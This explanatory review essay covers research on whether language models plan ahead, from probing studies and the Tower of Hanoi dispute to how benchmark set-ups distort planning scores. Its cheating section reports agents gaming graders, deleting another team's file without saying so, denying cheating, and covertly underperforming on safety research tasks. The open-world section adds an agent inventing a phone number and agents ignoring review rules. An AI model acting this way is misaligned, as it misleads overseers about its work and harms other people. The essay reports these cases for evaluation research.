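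Each network had two correct paths, such as 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2, and one incorrect path. After a model gave one correct path, the researchers measured how much information its earlier activations held about the other two. On short paths, the activations held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the incorrect one. On longer paths, which the model solved only 60% of the time, they held 1.45 times as much. A planner that compares alternatives would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not alter the activations, so they cannot tell whether the second path influenced the choice.

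### Does a model plan its reasoning before writing it?

When a model writes a long chain of thought, its activations might already encode where the chain will end. In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the rest of the chain from activations along the way. They used 12 kinds of task and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on those tasks.

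One task was to determine whether a digit appeared an odd or an even number of times in a sequence. Until the model had counted the last digit, the probes gave the correct answer a probability of about 50%, no better than guessing. The probability then jumped to 94% for Qwen3-32B and 97% for the other model.

This shows that the answer could not be read in advance, but a model can plan its steps without knowing the result. A person adding up a bill intends to go through every item but doesn't know the total until the end. The researchers also tested whether activations revealed the steps. For the specially trained model, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for each of the next two tokens. Accuracy then fell with distance, up to eight tokens ahead. It held up better on tasks such as counting digits, but the text in those tasks follows a regular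 pattern, such as 0, 2, 4, 6, which is predictable anyway.

The probes were also mostly poor at predicting how long the reasoning would be. They did well on the digit-counting task, but there the length depends mainly on the number of digits, which is available in the prompt.

These results are fairly good evidence against a detailed script for the whole chain. They are weaker evidence against a loose plan, because a model could intend to check three cases without having settled on the words. *No Global Plan* therefore claims more than the probes can show. The researchers later presented the work at the ICML conference under a more cautious title, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*

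On easier questions, especially general-knowledge ones, the probes could often detect some signal of the answer in the first few tokens of the chain. But this signal was usually less accurate than the answer the model gave when it had to respond without reasoning, so it looks more like a first guess than the result of hidden reasoning. The signal can still help decide when to skip the written reasoning. Xu and colleagues skipped it wherever the signal was very confident, which for Qwen3-32B meant 16% of commonsense questions and none of the digit-counting ones, with almost no loss of accuracy overall.

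A model can also settle on an answer and then write reasoning to support it. Maar and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and others (2023), in which models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote a justification for it. They see this as both forward and backward planning, since the answer comes first and shapes the text that leads to it. This is compatible with the digit-counting result, because the nudge gave the models an answer to aim for, whereas in the counting task they had to work it out.

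### Why some models plan more than others

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning uses some of a model's limited capacity, so training produces it only where it improves predictions enough to be worthwhile. The choice between "a" and "an" comes up constantly in English text, while couplets are rare. Their suggestion would explain why the same model plans in one task and improvises in another, and why larger models plan more.

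Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning. A model learns to predict each token of an existing text. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an" for the next prediction, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning may encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from whatever it has written. None of these studies tested that directly.

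Evidence on other kinds of training is mixed. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that training models to predict several tokens at once raised accuracy on the longer paths from 60% to 85%, but did not consistently make the models look further ahead. Maar and colleagues found that instruction tuning generally strengthened the signs of planning. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, instruction tuning greatly improved the choice between "is" and "are" but slightly worsened the choice between "a" and "an".

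Researchers need access to a model's activations for this work, so most of these experiments used open models, with no more than 32 billion parameters. The largest had 70 billion, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was also studied, dates from 2024. If a newer model solves a hard problem without writing any reasoning, it might be planning internally, or it might recognise the problem and need little planning. Researchers would have to examine its activations to tell.

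## When does a test score misstate planning ability?

Most people judge an agent's planning by its test score, without looking inside its network. That score can be too low if the test keeps the agent from showing its ability, and too high if an agent can pass without planning.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles above a certain size. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and other models on four puzzles. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy collapsed at around eight discs. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty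 of tokens left.

Critics objected that the answers were too long to write out. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and Lawsen (2025) estimated in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that each move takes about ten tokens.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
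| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write at most 64,000 tokens, so they could not write out the full solution to a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 13 or more discs. The final version of Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" leaves out those sizes.

The 64,000-token limit does not explain why models failed with eight discs. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply seemed to explain the failure by assuming that models wrote out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would have used up the tokens at about seven discs. Lawsen dropped the assumption after readers pointed out that models don't do this, and argued instead that they choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

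A limit on output length may account for some unfinished answers, but not for illegal moves. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, the first mistake typically came at around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a rerun with a 30,000-token budget in which no answer was cut short. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed with about eight discs or more.

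A more damaging objection was that Apple's river-crossing test included unsolvable puzzles and counted them as failures. In each puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the unsolvable puzzles. They reply that most of the models they tested already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with any solvable puzzle that used a boat for two or for four, so the failures with three pairs probably reflect those particular models.

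The models of early 2025 did make mistakes long before they reached their output limits, but this doesn't show that they were bad at planning. When Shojaee and colleagues gave models the solution method, they still failed at about the same puzzle size. A model that fails when given the method has trouble carrying out a plan, whether or not it could have found one.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, support this reading. They gave three models an explicit rule for moving ten discs, labelled the discs at random so that a memorised solution would be no use, and asked for the first *c* moves. Accuracy still fell as *c* grew. The results fitted a formula they had derived by assuming that small errors in the model's attention build up until they tip it towards a wrong token. In a simple case, the formula is

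accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*r c*²))

where *r* measures how noisy the model is. If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. Independent mistakes at a constant rate that gave the same 63% at 100 moves would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. Errors that build up can therefore look like a sudden collapse, although nothing changes in how the model works. The same formula fitted tasks as plain as reversing a list.

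Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy in a few trials. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it is weak evidence of planning.

### The same model with a different set-up

Researchers use *elicitation* to mean getting a model to show what it can do. Small choices in elicitation can change a test score a great deal, as three comparisons show.

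| Source | Model | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Some randomness in choosing each token, instead of always the likeliest | Blocks-world accuracy collapsed at 30 blocks instead of 4 |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two copies taking turns, instead of one working alone | Trouble with the Tower of Hanoi began at 4 discs instead of about 8 |
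| Raju and Netrapalli | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A prompt that marks the place of every digit | More accurate at multiplication than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt |

DeepSeek-R1 would have seemed barely able to handle four blocks if it had been tested only without randomness. Adding a second agent made Gemini worse, although people often recommend this for hard problems. The two copies of Gemini made mostly legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

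More reasoning does not always raise a model's score. Shojaee and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same total number of tokens with and without its reasoning mode. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on easy ones the model did as well or better without it, because it could make more attempts within the same token total.

The largest effect of a scaffold comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using fairly small models that do not reason at length. Their software asks for one move at a time and shows the model only what it needs for that move. It discards badly formatted answers, which are more likely to be wrong, and keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there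 is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

If the model gets each move right 99% of the time and doesn't use voting, it would probably make a mistake within the first 100 moves. If it votes on each move until one answer leads by three votes, it has about a 34% chance of finishing all million moves without an error. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%.

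Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also split the puzzle into short stages and did not have the same success, but they did not use voting. Meyerson and colleagues defined the steps in advance and say they were studying execution. Their result shows how reliably a scaffold can make weak models follow a procedure, but it is not evidence that those models can plan a million moves ahead.

### Cheating and withheld effort

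A grader usually checks something easier to measure than the task itself. If it checks only whether a disk has enough free space, an agent can pass by deleting files that people need. Agents can also alter the scoring program or find the answer somewhere they were not supposed to look. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the latter *solution contamination*. On a test of repairing software, for instance, an agent might look up how the developers fixed the bug. Solution contamination happens during the test, unlike contaminated training data, which gives a model an advantage beforehand.

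Cheating can raise a score considerably. Suppose an agent honestly solves 40 tasks out of 100 and fools the grader on a quarter of the rest. Its score is 55%, but the score doesn't show which 15 passes came from cheating. Some cheating may take planning, but then the score measures how well the agent planned to fool the grader.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In December 2026, the rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

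These rates show that the same weakness in a grader could badly distort a comparison between two models, but not how much any other benchmark score is inflated, since opportunities to cheat differ from test to test. Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it. NIST (2025) recommends searching transcripts for cheating. Its staff confirmed each case that its software found, but warn that the software may have missed others.

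A model can also score below its ability. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research.

### Success by routine

An agent can earn a high score without cheating and still not look ahead. In the blocks world, for example, it can solve any ordinary problem, whatever its size, with a fixed routine that starts by unstacking every block.

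The Tower of Hanoi has a routine too, which Raju and Netrapalli gave their models. To find the disc for move *n*, write *n* in binary and count from the right to the first 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disc moves. The smallest disc always moves in the same direction around the pegs, and any other disc has only one legal move. With this routine, a 15-disc puzzle takes about 128 times as many moves as an 8-disc one but needs no more foresight.

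The most impressive river-crossing result, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, has a similar explanation. One pair can ferry the others over, one pair at a time, so that every actor stays with their own agent. Anyone who has worked out the first two crossings can repeat them until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. The model did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work and no such shortcut exists.

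Researchers can design tests on which a routine fails but a planner should still succeed, for example by changing the rules. If the table has room for only three stacks, an agent with ten blocks cannot unstack them all and has to choose where to keep the ones it will need later. Changing only the names is not enough, because a strong model may still recognise the blocks world.

ARC-AGI-3 puts agents in unfamiliar games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra has reached human parity on it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. A memorised routine for an old puzzle could hardly explain that result, but the score depends on how well an agent works out the rules as well as how well it plans.

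Researchers can also change the goal midway. To move a tower to the third peg, an agent first gathers the smaller discs on the second peg so that the largest can move. If the researcher then asks for the tower on the second peg instead, those discs are in the way. An agent reciting the usual moves will continue with them, while one that is planning will start moving the smaller discs to the third peg.

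Another useful design has a tempting step that makes the goal impossible. Shojaee and colleagues used a puzzle called Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers must swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the empty space or jump forward over one checker of the other colour, and it can never move back. With two of each colour, the board might look like this after one move:

```
R _ R B B
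```

Sliding the left-hand red checker forward brings it closer to its goal, but gives `_ R R B B`, in which no checker can move. Jumping the blue checker over the red one gives `R B R _ B`, from which the puzzle can still be solved. A system that only checks whether a move makes progress could easily choose the slide.

The models did badly at this puzzle with as few as four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves to solve. But they did no better when they were given the solution method, so even here the failures may not be due to poor foresight. Any test of planning should compare results with and without the solution method.

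Finally, a test can score a plan's quality as well as its validity. Suppose the goal is only to move the top block of a ten-block tower to the table. The shortest plan takes one move, while unstacking everything and rebuilding takes 17. But a slightly better routine, which leaves correctly placed blocks alone, also finds the one-move plan. The problems therefore have to include real choices about which block to move first. On some problems of this kind, Gemini 3 Pro found a shortest plan only 10% of the time.

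A test score can misstate planning ability when the instructions don't match the scoring. Lawsen points out that Apple's blocks-world prompt asked for the fewest possible moves, but the program that checked the answers accepted any valid plan. A model that followed the prompt may have tried to solve a much harder problem than the one it was scored on.

### Open-world evaluations

Small puzzles leave out much of what makes real plans fail, such as unclear instructions and websites that don't work. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) propose giving an agent one or a few long, real tasks and judging its work mainly by reading the record of what it did. People may help the agent with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

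Some researchers argue that benchmark scores can overstate or understate an agent's planning ability. Developers can train an agent on any task precise enough for a program to grade, so a high score may not carry over to messier work. An agent that plans well may still fail because a website requires it to prove that it is human, or because nobody can afford to give it a large budget on hundreds of tasks.

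In the first trial, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes, it wrote a breathing-exercise app and a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of where its login details were stored.

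The record included details that a pass or fail score would have left out. Building the app cost $25, but checking on Apple's review cost about $975. Partway through the wait, the agent began handing these checks to other agents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. It did this without being asked, which is some evidence that it could revise its approach during a long task. It also invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms. The researchers had told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to make up the number.

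This method gives detail, but nobody can repeat the test exactly, because websites change and a later agent might find an account of the first attempt online. One success shows that an agent can do a task, but not how often it would succeed. Two runs by the same agent may differ more than runs by two different agents, so the method is a poor way to rank models. Human help can also make it hard to tell how much the agent did by itself.

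Some of the same researchers have since tried a version with better-informed judges. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that the agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to get their work reviewed. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, but a test of short tasks would probably miss this kind of planning failure.

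### What to ask before trusting a planning score

A planning score is much easier to interpret with these facts:

- **The set-up:** the exact model, its reasoning effort, its tools and scaffold, and any help from people.
- **The limits:** how many tokens and how much time and money the agent could use, and how many attempts ran out.
- **The problems:** whether they were new to the model, and whether someone checked that each had a solution.
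- **The grading:** what the grader accepts as success, and whether anyone searched the transcripts for cheating.
- **The spread:** how many times the agent tried each task, and the margin of error, which for a time horizon can easily be a factor of two.
- **The effect of a supplied plan:** how much better the agent does when it only has to carry out someone else's plan.
- **The score of a simple routine:** if a program that never looks ahead does as well on the same problems, the agent's score is very weak evidence of planning.
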